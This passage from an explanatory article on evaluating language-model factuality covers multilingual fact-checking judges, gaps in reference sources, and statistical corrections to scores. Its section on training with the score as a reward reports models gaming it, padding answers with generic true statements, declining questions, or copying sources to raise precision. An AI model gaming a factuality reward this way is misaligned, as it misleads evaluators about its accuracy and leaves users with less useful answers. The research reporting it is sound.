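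A smaller judge may fail even when it receives the right evidence. Azime and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested labelled about 33% of African-language claims correctly, the rate expected from guessing among three labels. Highlighting the relevant sentences did not help consistently. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised one 14-billion-parameter model's score from 34% to as much as 77%, so it is worth trying examples before rejecting a small judge.

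Vu and colleagues had two open models judge the same claims in nine languages. The judges' rankings of the models that wrote the claims were similar across languages, but the scores varied considerably. The researchers concluded that the method can compare models within one language but is not suitable for comparing performance across languages.

### Translation into English

Translation helps most when the judge is weak in the original language. Vu and colleagues translated Gemini's Bengali biographies and the matching Wikipedia pages into English, then compared the verdicts with the internet labels.

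| Judge | Agreement in Bengali | Agreement after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 80% |
| Gemini Pro | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 84% |

The order of translation and retrieval also matters. With Gemini as the judge, translating the Bengali page into English before retrieval raised agreement with people who had used the same page from 72% to 80%. Translating the passages after retrieval instead lowered agreement from 72% to 70%, so much of the benefit came from retrieving in English. Translation made little difference to retrieval in Spanish or Arabic.

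For GPT-4's Bengali biographies, translating the reference page raised the automatic score from 53.0% to 61.9%, almost the same as the 61.2% that people reached by reading the page in Bengali. Translation closed the gap due to the software, but the 36-point gap due to the source remained because translating a page cannot add facts to it.

A test with evidence in four European languages gives similar results for small judges. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, took 190 claims in each language from a collection of published fact-checks. Nearly all of the English, Greek and Romanian claims were false. The models received the fact-checkers' articles without any sentences that gave away the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B was 80% accurate in English, 71% in German, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. When the Greek and Romanian claims were translated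 into English, its accuracy rose to 64% for Greek and 51% for Romanian.

The claims differed between languages, which may explain part of the original gap but can't explain the improvement after translation, because the Greek and Romanian claims stayed the same. The size of the improvement depends on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B rose only from 47% to 51% in Greek and from 34% to 43% in Romanian.

Accuracy here is little more than the share of claims that a model labelled "refuted", because only that label counted as correct. The German figure equals 134 of the 190 claims, but only 109 should have been refuted, so it must include wrong verdicts. The test shows that small judges are far less likely to label a claim "refuted" in Greek or Romanian, but it doesn't measure how well they recognise true claims or insufficient evidence. A low refuted share is therefore even weaker evidence of accuracy in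 these languages than in English.

Translation is also least reliable in the languages for which evaluators most need it. Shen and colleagues compared fact-checking models trained on passages written in the original languages with models trained on machine-translated passages. The models trained on original passages scored about 7.5 points higher on two outside tests, and their advantage was largest in languages that the translation software handled badly.

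### More passages, web search and model-written background

Vu and colleagues tried three other remedies, all with Gemini as the judge. They gave it 20 passages instead of eight, replaced Wikipedia with Google searches, or kept the Wikipedia passages and added background text that GPT-4 wrote from memory. In the table, the first number in each cell is agreement with the internet labels for Gemini's biographies, and the second is agreement for GPT-4's.

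| Evidence given to the judge | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Wikipedia passages | 74% / 74% | 78% / 78% | 61% / 55% |
| 20 Wikipedia passages | 77% / 79% | 80% / 81% | 69% / 66% |
| Google search results | 83% / 90% | 80% / 86% | 87% / 88% |
| Wikipedia passages and GPT-4's background text | 85% / 92% | 84% / 85% | 75% / 71% |

Giving the judge more passages improved agreement in every language tested, most of all in Bengali, where retrieval was weakest. But the average Bengali page has only about 13 passages, so 20 passages usually cover the whole page. The score for GPT-4's Bengali biographies rose to 63.5%, still 34 points below the score from the internet labels, and better retrieval from the same pages could not close that gap.

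Web search helped much more with Bengali, raising the confirmation rate for GPT-4's claims from 0.54 to 0.89 and the supported share from 53% to 88%. For Gemini's Bengali biographies, the software accepted 29 more true claims and about 3 more false ones per 100 claims checked.

The trade-off was much worse in Arabic. For Gemini's biographies, web search led the software to accept about 9 more true claims per 100 checked, but also 7 more false ones. The share of false claims it accepted rose from about 15% to 37%. (These figures are approximate because the published rows imply slightly different totals of true claims.) The share of claims it marked as supported reached 72%, above the 69% that people found, but its agreement with their labels rose by only two points. Gemini's Arabic contained more errors than any other set in the study, and the Arabic pages already confirmed three quarters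 of its true claims. There were therefore fewer omissions for web search to fix and more false claims that the software could accept by mistake.

Shah's tests suggest how a poor web page could mislead a judge. When Shah deleted 40% of the sentences most relevant to each English claim, Llama's accuracy fell from 80% to 56%. When Shah altered important details in the same share of sentences, accuracy fell to 22%. If that result holds for other judges, wrong details on a page can lower accuracy more than missing ones.

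GPT-4 produced the background text by turning each claim into a question and writing an answer. Although nobody had verified this text, it worked surprisingly well in Spanish and Arabic. In Bengali, it helped less than web search, presumably because GPT-4 recalled fewer relevant facts or expressed them less well.

The method is risky when the model that writes the background text also wrote the biography. With GPT-4's background text, the judge accepted 79% of the false claims in GPT-4's Spanish biographies, up from 30% with Wikipedia passages alone. For Gemini's Spanish biographies, the share rose from 18% to 33%. GPT-4 made few false claims, so the 79% and 30% figures rest on few cases, but its background text probably repeated some of its own mistakes. Evaluators who use the method should take the background text from a different model and, as with other checks from memory, use it only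 as a filter.

### Whether models make more errors in other languages

Short questions about facts in a database test a model's knowledge without relying on Wikipedia pages. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B about 2,000 facts from Wikidata. GPT-4o's error rate was 22% for English, 36% for languages with medium-sized Wikipedia editions and 44% for those with small ones. Qwen's rates were 28%, 39% and 48%. Both models declined to answer fewer than 3% of the questions.

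These results point to a real weakness, though some of the answers counted as errors may be true but missing from Wikidata, such as a second citizenship. The facts linked to small editions may also be more obscure, in which case part of the difference would come from the subject rather than the language.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, also found higher hallucination rates in languages with fewer resources. They trained software to mark the invented parts of answers and applied it to five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worst in Icelandic, where up to 60% of its answers contained at least one hallucination. Larger models generally did better.

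*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) reports a different pattern. It covers 30 languages and six families of open models, and uses Wikipedia articles as the references for long answers. The models produced more hallucinated text in well-resourced languages, but only because they wrote more. After adjusting for length, the researchers found no apparent link between a language's hallucination rate and the amount of digital text in it. Small models hallucinated more than large ones, and models that support many languages hallucinated more than those that support few.

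The disagreement may come from the choice of models, languages or questions. Both projects also relied on trained detectors. A detector that misses more errors in Icelandic or Swahili would make the models look more accurate in those languages than they are, while one that flags unfamiliar but correct wording would make them look less accurate. Neither pattern should be attributed to the language alone until native speakers have measured the detector's errors in each language.

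## Comparing models and topics when coverage differs

People often use factuality scores to compare the accuracy of two models, or of one model on two topics. An incomplete source can still support these comparisons if the checker confirms true claims at about the same rate for both models or both topics. That condition is easier to meet when comparing models than when comparing topics.

### When the order holds

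The formula for the supported share can be rearranged as $s = f + p(c - f)$. If models A and B have the same confirmation rate $c$ and false acceptance rate $f$, their scores differ by

$$s_A - s_B = (p_A - p_B)(c - f)$$

The more accurate model scores higher as long as the checker confirms true claims more often than it accepts false ones, but the gap in scores is smaller than the gap in accuracy. For example, if the checker confirms 60% of true claims and accepts no false ones, two models with accuracies of 95% and 85% score 57% and 51%, which is a gap of six points instead of ten.

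Gaps in coverage distort comparisons of error rates more. If 10% of an old model's claims are wrong and 3% of a new model's are, the error rate has fallen by 70%. But if the reference source confirms only 90% of correct claims, the unsupported shares are 19% and 12.7%, so the error rate appears to have fallen by only a third.

Confirmation rates should be similar when both models answer the same prompts with about as many claims of the same kind. Amatya and colleagues tested one such pair, a Llama 3 model and a version that Huang and Chen had trained for factuality. On 190 prompts, both wrote about 46 claims per answer. The trained version scored 2.7 points higher on a 100-point scale with evidence from web search, and 3.1 points higher with evidence from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia.

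Smaller differences are less stable, and a lead of a point or two may depend on the reference source even when every model answers the same prompts. Amatya and colleagues also trained another Llama model with five published methods, then checked biographies from all six versions against both web search results and each person's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's average score was 35% with web results and 14% with Wikipedia. Three of the trained versions scored up to 1.3 points below the untrained model with web results, but two of those three scored above it with Wikipedia. A fourth was seven points below with web results and remained clearly below with Wikipedia.

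### How the order reverses

Suppose the checker accepts no false claims. Model A is 95% accurate and writes about minor rivers, where the checker confirms 60% of true claims. Model B is 85% accurate and writes about capital cities, where the checker confirms 90%.

$$s_A = 0.95 \times 0.60 = 57\% \qquad s_B = 0.85 \times 0.90 = 76.5\%$$

The less accurate model leads by almost 20 points. Model A would lead only if the confirmation rate for rivers rose above about 81%.

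Evaluators would rarely give two models different topics knowingly, but they often compare one model's scores across topics, regions or languages, and the same arithmetic applies there. Model A would score 85.5% on capital cities, and a reader could wrongly conclude that it knows far less about rivers. Rates differ this much in practice. For GPT-4's biographies, $c$ was 0.74 in Spanish and 0.54 in Bengali. Models that choose their own subjects could also end up with different rates, although the three models that Saeed and Razniewski compared ranked in the same order on shared subjects as on their own.

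The scores limit how much coverage can explain. As long as $c$ is larger than $f$, no model can score above $c$. If the models make similar claims about a topic, $c$ for that topic is therefore at least as high as the highest score any of them gets.

### Subjects from real conversations

In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on subjects that people had mentioned to chatbots. They extracted names from a million conversations, removed those with several meanings, and saved the usable pages among the top ten Google results for each. After they dropped subjects with no usable page, 7,917 remained, ranging from Nigeria and Crohn's disease to a driving school and an energy drink. For 52% of them, the saved pages included no Wikipedia article.

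The researchers asked each model to write a paragraph about each subject, then checked the claims against the saved pages using FActScore's method. The table shows, for each of five models, the share of claims the pages supported and the share of subjects the model wrote about rather than declined.

| Model | People | Culture | Geography | Computing | Finance | All subjects | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
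| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 94% | 93% | 94% | 92% | 93% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 95% | 94% | 94% | 91% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 93% | 92% | 92% | 89% | 89% | 97% |
| Llama-3-70B | 81% | 89% | 90% | 89% | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 76% | 85% | 86% | 82% | 75% | 99% |

Mistral-7B scored 59% on people and 85% on geography, and missing evidence cannot explain most of that 26-point gap. GPT-4o scored 88% on people, so the checker must confirm at least 88% of true claims like GPT-4o's. If it confirmed Mistral's true claims at the same rate, Mistral's accuracy on people was at most 59/0.88, or 67%. Its accuracy on geography was at least 85% if the checker accepted no false claims, so at least 18 of the 26 points reflect real errors. Missing evidence could have lowered Mistral's score on people further if Mistral wrote obscure true claims that GPT-4o left out, but a small model is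 unlikely to produce many of those.

The same argument cannot establish why GPT-4o's score drops six points from geography to people, because a slightly lower confirmation rate for people could account for the whole drop.

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues also found that all eight models they compared did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page, and that the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o dropped the most. But this comparison used a strict score, which gives an answer one point if every claim is supported and zero if any claim fails or the model declines to answer.

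A strict score magnifies small differences in coverage. GPT-4o's answers contained about 27 claims on average. If all 27 are true and the checker confirms each one independently with probability $c$, the answer passes with probability $c^{27}$, which is 58% when $c$ is 0.98 and 33% when $c$ is 0.96. A two-point difference in the confirmation rate could therefore lower a perfect model's score by 25 points. Such a difference is plausible because the first group of subjects has an encyclopedia article among its sources and the second does not. Two models that searched the web as they wrote also did worse on the second group, so gaps in a model's memory are probably not the whole explanation.

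For 50 subjects, the researchers reviewed every claim from three of the models that the checker had rejected. They found that 26% of the rejected claims from Claude 3 Haiku, 19% from GPT-4o and 27% from Llama-3-70B were not actual mistakes, and concluded that the checker affects the models about equally.

Although these rates are similar, Llama lost more points than GPT-4o because the checker rejected more of its claims. Applying the rates to the full results would add 3.5 points to Llama's score but only 1.5 to GPT-4o's. The three models would stay in the same order, with scores of about 95% for Haiku, 94% for GPT-4o and 90% for Llama. The rates are consistent with samples of only 27 to 45 claims per model, so they are rough. The review also attributed every wrongly rejected claim to retrieval or judging, so it may have counted true claims as model mistakes when the saved pages omitted them.

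### National leaders in nine languages

For *Multi-FAct*, GPT-4 wrote biographies in nine languages of the people who led each country in 2015. GPT-3.5 translated them into English, and a small Mistral model checked the claims against each leader's English Wikipedia article. For leaders from each continent, the table gives the share of claims that were supported in four of the languages, and the average for all nine.

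| Language of the biography | Africa | Americas | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| Swahili | 64% | 64% | 59% | 61% |
| Arabic | 49% | 56% | 49% | 52% |
| Chinese | 45% | 50% | 48% | 51% |
| Average of nine languages | 57% | 59% | 57% | 58% |

Shafayat, Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is more accurate about North America and Europe. Leaders from the Americas had the highest score in six of the nine languages, but the differences are small. On average, they scored about three points higher than leaders from Africa and Asia, while European leaders scored about one point higher than leaders from Africa and Asia.

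Differences in coverage alone could produce gaps of this size. If GPT-4 were equally accurate about every continent, confirmation rates of 0.76 for African leaders and 0.80 for American ones would be enough to produce the gap between them. English Wikipedia's coverage could easily differ that much, and the researchers acknowledge its Western bias. They also found that shorter articles in other languages gave less reliable scores, so comparing the lengths of the English articles by continent would be a useful first check.

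The gaps between languages are harder to attribute to the source, because biographies in every language covered the same leaders and were checked against the same English articles. Chinese biographies averaged 49% and English ones 62%. Translation probably doesn't explain the gap either, because the average scores were off by at most four points when the researchers applied the method to translations of biographies that people had already checked. The Chinese texts may have included more details that English Wikipedia omits, but GPT-4 probably also made more errors in Chinese.

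A reversal in the models' ranking can also be real. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 on the English biographies (70% to 62%) but lower in Bengali (36% to 58%). Since the source was the same, the change probably came from the models' answers.

### Newer evidence on regions

Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, tested how well models judge the accuracy of statements rather than how accurately they write. They collected 600 statements from the news, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true and half false. The models judged each statement three times, first from memory, then with access to Wikipedia, and finally with the news report or fact-check it came from. The researchers counted "unclear" as a wrong answer.

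The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the models were on statements from North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific than on those from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

| Evidence | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 14 | 14 |
| Wikipedia | 19 | 29 | 16 |
| The original article | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gap almost disappeared when the models had the right article, so they could understand articles about Africa about as well as articles about other places. With Wikipedia, the gap doubled for Sonnet and hardly changed for the other two. GPT-4o answered "unclear" for 396 of the 600 statements, probably because an encyclopedia leaves out most news items. A factuality score from such a judge would favour text about richer regions even if the text were equally accurate for every region. But there was also a gap when the models had no evidence,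 which suggests that they knew less about the other regions.

*ListQA* (2026), a test that asks for lists of facts drawn from Wikipedia, reports a similar pattern. Models did best on the Americas and Europe and worst on Africa and Asia. North America supplies 78% of the questions, so a model's overall score is a poor measure of its performance on other continents.

A third design removes much of the difference in coverage by using only questions that the reference article can answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* used GPT-4 to write such questions from Wikipedia articles in each language, and a manual check in five languages found that 98% of the questions met this condition. The average hallucination rate was lowest in Sindhi, at 6% of the text, although the Sindhi Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, and highest in Hebrew, at 17%. The result is consistent with thin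 pages causing part of the gap elsewhere, but it comes from small models and a trained detector, so it can't show how large that part is.

### Declining, playing safe and copying

Even with the same prompts, models can end up writing about different subjects if some decline more often. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest supported share in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, 93.4% against 92.3% for GPT-4o, but it declined more than a quarter of the subjects. When Zhao, Goyal and colleagues kept only the subjects that all five leading models had answered, GPT-4o scored 95.1% and Haiku 93.7%. GPT-3.5 rose from 88.8% to 93.7%. (The counts don't quite fit. The researchers report 5,891 shared subjects, but Haiku's response rate implies that it answered only about 5,750.)

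A model can score higher by declining questions on poorly covered subjects, even if it is no more accurate. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on every subject, and the checker confirms 95% of true claims on three quarters of the subjects and 60% on the rest. The model scores 82% if it answers everything and 90% if it declines the poorly covered quarter. Comparing models only on subjects they all answered removes this advantage, but it also excludes many of the rare subjects that users ask about.

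An extreme case comes from a short-answer test that Amatya and colleagues repeated. One training method raised a model's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the trained model declined 93% of the 500 questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

A model can also score higher by making safer claims. Huang and Chen point out that it could get very high precision by stating only the fact it is most confident of. Obvious statements can also raise the score. *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* credits a text for the claim that the University of Cambridge is a university, and then for several variations on that claim.

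To see which claims pay, let $q$ be the chance that the checker supports one more claim, $S$ the number already supported and $n$ the number checked. Adding the claim raises the expected supported share only if

$$q > \frac{S}{n}$$

VeriScore is more lenient because it also rewards the number of supported claims. While $S$ is below the target number $K$, adding a claim raises the expected score if $q$ is more than half the current score.

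If the checker accepts no false claims, $q$ is the probability that the claim is true multiplied by the confirmation rate for true claims of that type. Suppose a model writing about the potter from the earlier example has a score of 80% so far. It assigns a 90% probability to the birthplace, and the checker would confirm a correct birthplace 95% of the time, so $q$ is 0.86 and including the birthplace raises both scores. The model assigns a 100% probability to the regional craft prize, but the checker would confirm such a prize only 30% of the time, so including it lowers both scores even though it is more likely to be true than the birthplace.

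The target number $K$ also matters when comparing results from different papers. When Amatya and colleagues changed $K$ from 5 to 29, the untrained model's score on the same biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33. The treatment of answers without claims can also decide a ranking. One trained model mostly wrote single words, and its average precision on a set of general questions was 10% if answers without claims counted as zero and 78% if they were left out.

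A model also gains an advantage by copying the source, because every copied claim has evidence there and the wording is easy to match. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes an extreme case, in which a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question would score very highly despite being useless.

Web search does not guarantee this advantage. *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* found support for 85% of the claims made by Perplexity's Sonar-Large, which adds web search to Llama-3-70B. That was two percentage points lower than for Llama on its own. The researchers also examined 119 rejected claims from two other models with web search. In 44% of cases the model had misreported a retrieved page, in 28% the checker was wrong, and in 18% pages contradicted each other, for example about whether a Microsoft researcher was a deputy or an assistant managing director.

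### When the score becomes a training reward

A model trained on such a score could learn to leave out true claims that the source lacks, such as the potter's prize.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several rewards based on VeriScore's verdicts. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, judging overall quality, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

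| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Supported share | 70% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 44% |
| Supported share and number of supported claims | 75% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 37% |
| Supported share and relevance | 68% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54% |

The second reward produced the best factuality figures but the least popular answers. The researchers found the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model identified Leon Wildes as an immigration attorney, wrote that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

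Amatya and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they repeated the training with about a tenth of the steps. One of their models wrote that it had no information on the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The answer scored 0.93 on the factuality part of the reward, out of a maximum just under 1. Precision rose by only one to three points in this shorter run, so the run does not confirm the large gains in the table.

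Adding relevance to the reward made the answers more useful, but it doesn't solve the coverage problem. A relevant fact, such as the potter's prize, still earns no reward if the search results omit it. A checklist prepared in advance has the same limitation. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by building its reward around verified facts that the original model had already stated. Those facts would not include any true ones that the verification step could not confirm.

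In the experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, training removed more than half of the unsupported claims, but the researchers did not measure how many of the removed claims were true. To find out, they could collect claims that the untrained model makes and the checker rejects, and have people confirm some of them in books or archives. They could then match each confirmed claim with a supported one that the untrained model states equally often, and count how many of each the trained model still makes. If the trained model drops more of the confirmed claims than the supported ones, the reward has made it omit true information that the checker's source lacks.

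## Auditing, correcting and reporting a score

To correct a score for gaps in the source, people have to check a sample of the claims against better sources than the checker had. This shows how many unsupported claims are true and how many supported claims are false, so an evaluator can estimate the model's true accuracy $p$ from the supported share $s$.

### Drawing the sample

The evaluator first divides the claims into groups within which the checker should confirm true claims at about the same rate. Topic, popularity and language all affect that rate, but three topics, three levels of popularity and four languages already make 36 groups. An audit of 200 claims would then have only five or six per group. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to allocate a limited number of human labels. In one case, 100 labels spread over 40 groups left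 30 groups with two labels each, and halving the number of groups reduced the error. A small audit should therefore divide claims only by the one or two factors across which coverage probably differs most, often popularity and language.

Within each group, the evaluator draws separate random samples of supported and unsupported claims. Unsupported claims should usually make up more of the sample because their truth is harder to predict, but supported claims need checking too, even when their automatic scores are high. For one question-answering system that Liu and colleagues studied, a rule based on the automatic scores cut the number of human checks in the highest-scoring group from 25 to five, although people had found that 23% of the answers in that group lacked support. The squared error of the final estimate rose by 72%.

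If a sample includes equal numbers from groups of unequal size, the results need to be weighted by group size to estimate an overall rate. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) took about 100 questions from each of three datasets. Annotators found hallucinations in 72% of the answers for one dataset and about 30% for each of the others, for an unweighted average of about 45%. If the first dataset made up 80% of real use, the overall rate would be 64%. The paper therefore uses its sample to compare checkers, not to estimate how often models hallucinate.

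### Settling the claims

Auditors need wider sources than the checker had. In the *LLMpedia* audit, Saeed and Razniewski gave their annotator each claim with the evidence the judge had seen. An annotator can catch some of the judge's mistakes this way, but can't confirm a true claim that the evidence omits. To check whether a potter won a craft prize, an auditor might need a local newspaper archive or a reply from the prize's organisers.

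Auditing claims in other languages requires people who can search in those languages. Vu and colleagues hired two native speakers for each of their three languages. The pairs' agreement, adjusted for chance, was between 73 and 80, where 100 is perfect. A second person need not repeat the whole audit. Min and colleagues, for example, had two people label only 10% of their data.

Auditors should not see the checker's verdict before they judge a claim. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which draws people towards agreeing with it. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), annotators searched the web without seeing the automatic labels, and their own labels matched 84% of them. They checked only 50 items, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 71% to 93%.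 Correcting a score also requires separate counts of the true claims the checker rejected and the false claims it accepted, which a single agreement rate doesn't give.

This work is slow. At ten minutes per claim, an audit of 200 claims would take 33 hours and cost about $830 at $25 an hour, the most that Min and colleagues paid. Annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual set of claims, labelled about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds, which left no time to search archives.

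### The simple correction

A model's true claims are either supported or unsupported. If $u$ is the share of supported claims that are true, and $t$ is the share of unsupported claims that are true, then

$$p = s\,u + (1-s)\,t$$

If every supported claim is right, $u$ is 1 and the formula becomes

$$p \approx s + (1-s)\,t$$

Suppose a model writes 5,000 claims and the checker supports 3,000 of them, so the score is 60%. Auditors look up 50 of the supported claims and find 49 true. They look up 150 of the unsupported claims and find 95 true. The estimated accuracy is 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.633, or 84%. The shorter formula gives 85% because it counts every supported claim as true.

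The audit's size limits how precisely the score can be corrected. ChatGPT scored 16% on the rarest people, and the web search for 30 unsupported claims about rarely mentioned people found support for three. The table shows the ranges that larger audits would have given if they had also found 10% of the claims to be true. Each range is a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time.

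| True claims found | Range for $t$ | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 2% to 27% | 18% to 38% |
| 10 of 100 | 5% to 18% | 20% to 31% |
| 30 of 300 | 7% to 14% | 22% to 28% |

With 30 claims, the corrected score could be barely above the original or more than twice as high. The same small audit would create less uncertainty for a model that scored 90%, because it would apply to only a tenth of the claims. The corrected score would be between 90% and 93%. But the estimated error rate would still be anywhere from about 7% to 10%, too wide a range to show whether a new model makes a fifth fewer errors than an old one.

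These ranges assume that the claims are independent, but claims from one biography are not, because a page that omits someone's teaching career will support none of the claims about it. The real ranges are therefore wider unless each audited claim comes from a different text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole documents. The researchers drew 82 papers at random from their set of 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the corrected figure. They did this 10,000 times and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

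### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The fuller correction comes from medicine, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the checker's confirmation rate $c$ and false acceptance rate $f$. Solving the earlier formula for the supported share, $s = f + p(c-f)$, for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{s-f}{c-f}$$

In the example, the audit implies that about 2,940 of the supported claims and 1,267 of the unsupported ones are true. The checker therefore confirmed 2,940 of 4,207 true claims, so $c$ is 0.70. It accepted 60 of 793 false ones, so $f$ is 0.076. The formula gives

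$$p = \frac{0.60-0.076}{0.70-0.076} \approx 0.84$$

This matches the first correction because both use the same audit of the same claims. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is useful for applying an audit of one model's claims to another model.

### Reusing an audit for another model

Because $t$ depends on the model's accuracy, it rarely carries over from one model to another, but the rates $c$ and $f$ can stay the same when accuracy changes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and found that the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained accurate when the audited and scored claims differed only in how many were true, while the other corrections they tested became biased.

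The Bengali biographies by GPT-4 and Gemini allow a test with real claims. The table shows each model's score corrected with rates from the other model's audit.

| Method | Gemini's accuracy | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44% | 53% |
| The other model's $t$ | 97% | 85% |
| The other model's $c$ and $f$ | 78% | 101% |
| People with internet access | 82% | 97.5% |

The estimates that use $t$ are off by 12 to 15 points and rank the two models in the wrong order. Those that use $c$ and $f$ are off by about four points. One of these is above 100%, which can happen when the formula uses imperfect rates, and an evaluator would report it as 100%.

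The estimate of 78% is uncertain because GPT-4 probably made fewer than 40 false claims in Bengali in this sample, and the checker accepted about three of them. The false acceptance rate could plausibly be between 2% and 22%. Gemini's corrected score would be 80% at the lower rate and 68% at the higher one.

Correcting a score with rates from another language gives much worse results. Gemini's corrected Bengali score would be 48% instead of 82% with the rates from its own Spanish biographies, because the Spanish pages confirmed far more of the true claims.

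A judge's error rates can also differ too much between two models in the same language to be shared safely. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a Mistral model grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was about five points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 13 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The gap $c-f$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

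The formula divides by $c-f$, so a small difference between $c$ and $f$ magnifies every error in the audit. Having too few false claims in the audit can also make the correction unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used this correction to estimate how often models recommended titles that were missing from a catalogue. For films, one of the two rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. Before reusing an audit, an evaluator should check a sample of claims from each model and compare the rates.

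### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference is a family of methods for combining a small human sample with automatic labels for everything. The auditors check a random sample of one model's claims, and the evaluator measures how far the automatic labels differ from theirs. In its adjustable form, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(s - s_{\text{audit}})$$

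Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of audited claims that people found true, $s_{\text{audit}}$ is the share of the same claims that the checker supported, and $s$ is the supported share of all claims outside the audit. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the automatic labels count. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$, it is the original version of the method, which adds the average difference between human and automatic labels to the automatic score.

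Suppose people find 170 of 200 audited claims true, or 85%, and the checker supported 62% of those 200 but 60% of the rest. The sample probably contains slightly too many true claims. Weighting the difference between the checker's two rates by one third gives an estimate of 0.85 + 0.33 × (0.60 − 0.62), or about 84%.

The checker's bias cancels out because it affects both $s$ and $s_{\text{audit}}$. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen in advance, even if the automatic labels are biased. This requires a random sample from the model being scored, and the evaluator must not have used the audited claims to improve the checker's prompt. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compares such reuse to choosing an analysis after seeing the data.

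These methods differ considerably in precision. The table shows results from standard formulas for the earlier example of 5,000 claims with a true accuracy of about 84%, assuming the 200 audited claims are independent.

| Method | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of one | ±6.5 |
| Human labels alone | ±5.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±4.5 |
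| Separate samples of 50 supported and 150 unsupported claims | ±3.9 |

Two of the corrections do worse than ignoring the automatic labels, which fits other findings. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimator when the audited claims come from the same data as the rest. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that human labels alone would be more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator with any of the judges.

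How much the automatic labels help depends on $\rho^2$, the square of their correlation with the human ones. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that a combined sample is worth, where $n$ is the number of audited claims and $N$ is the number of all claims:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.22, so 200 audited claims are worth about 252. Arawjo recommends a value of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. A source with many gaps lowers the correlation even if the judge makes no mistakes, so automatic labels save the least human work where coverage is worst. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels needed to detect a difference of a given size.

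Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition and reports no results below 15. Thirty labels may be enough for the method to work, but the ChatGPT audit shows that they can establish little. In small samples, choosing the weight from the same labels adds further error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that the adjustable version can do worse than human labels alone in some practical settings, and that its intervals can be too narrow.

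For most factuality audits, it is probably best to sample supported and unsupported claims separately and apply the simple correction. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with finer groups. When they sorted items into ten groups by automatic score and sampled each group in proportion to its size, even the best linear correction reduced the squared error by only a further 1% to 5%.

### When the auditors find nothing

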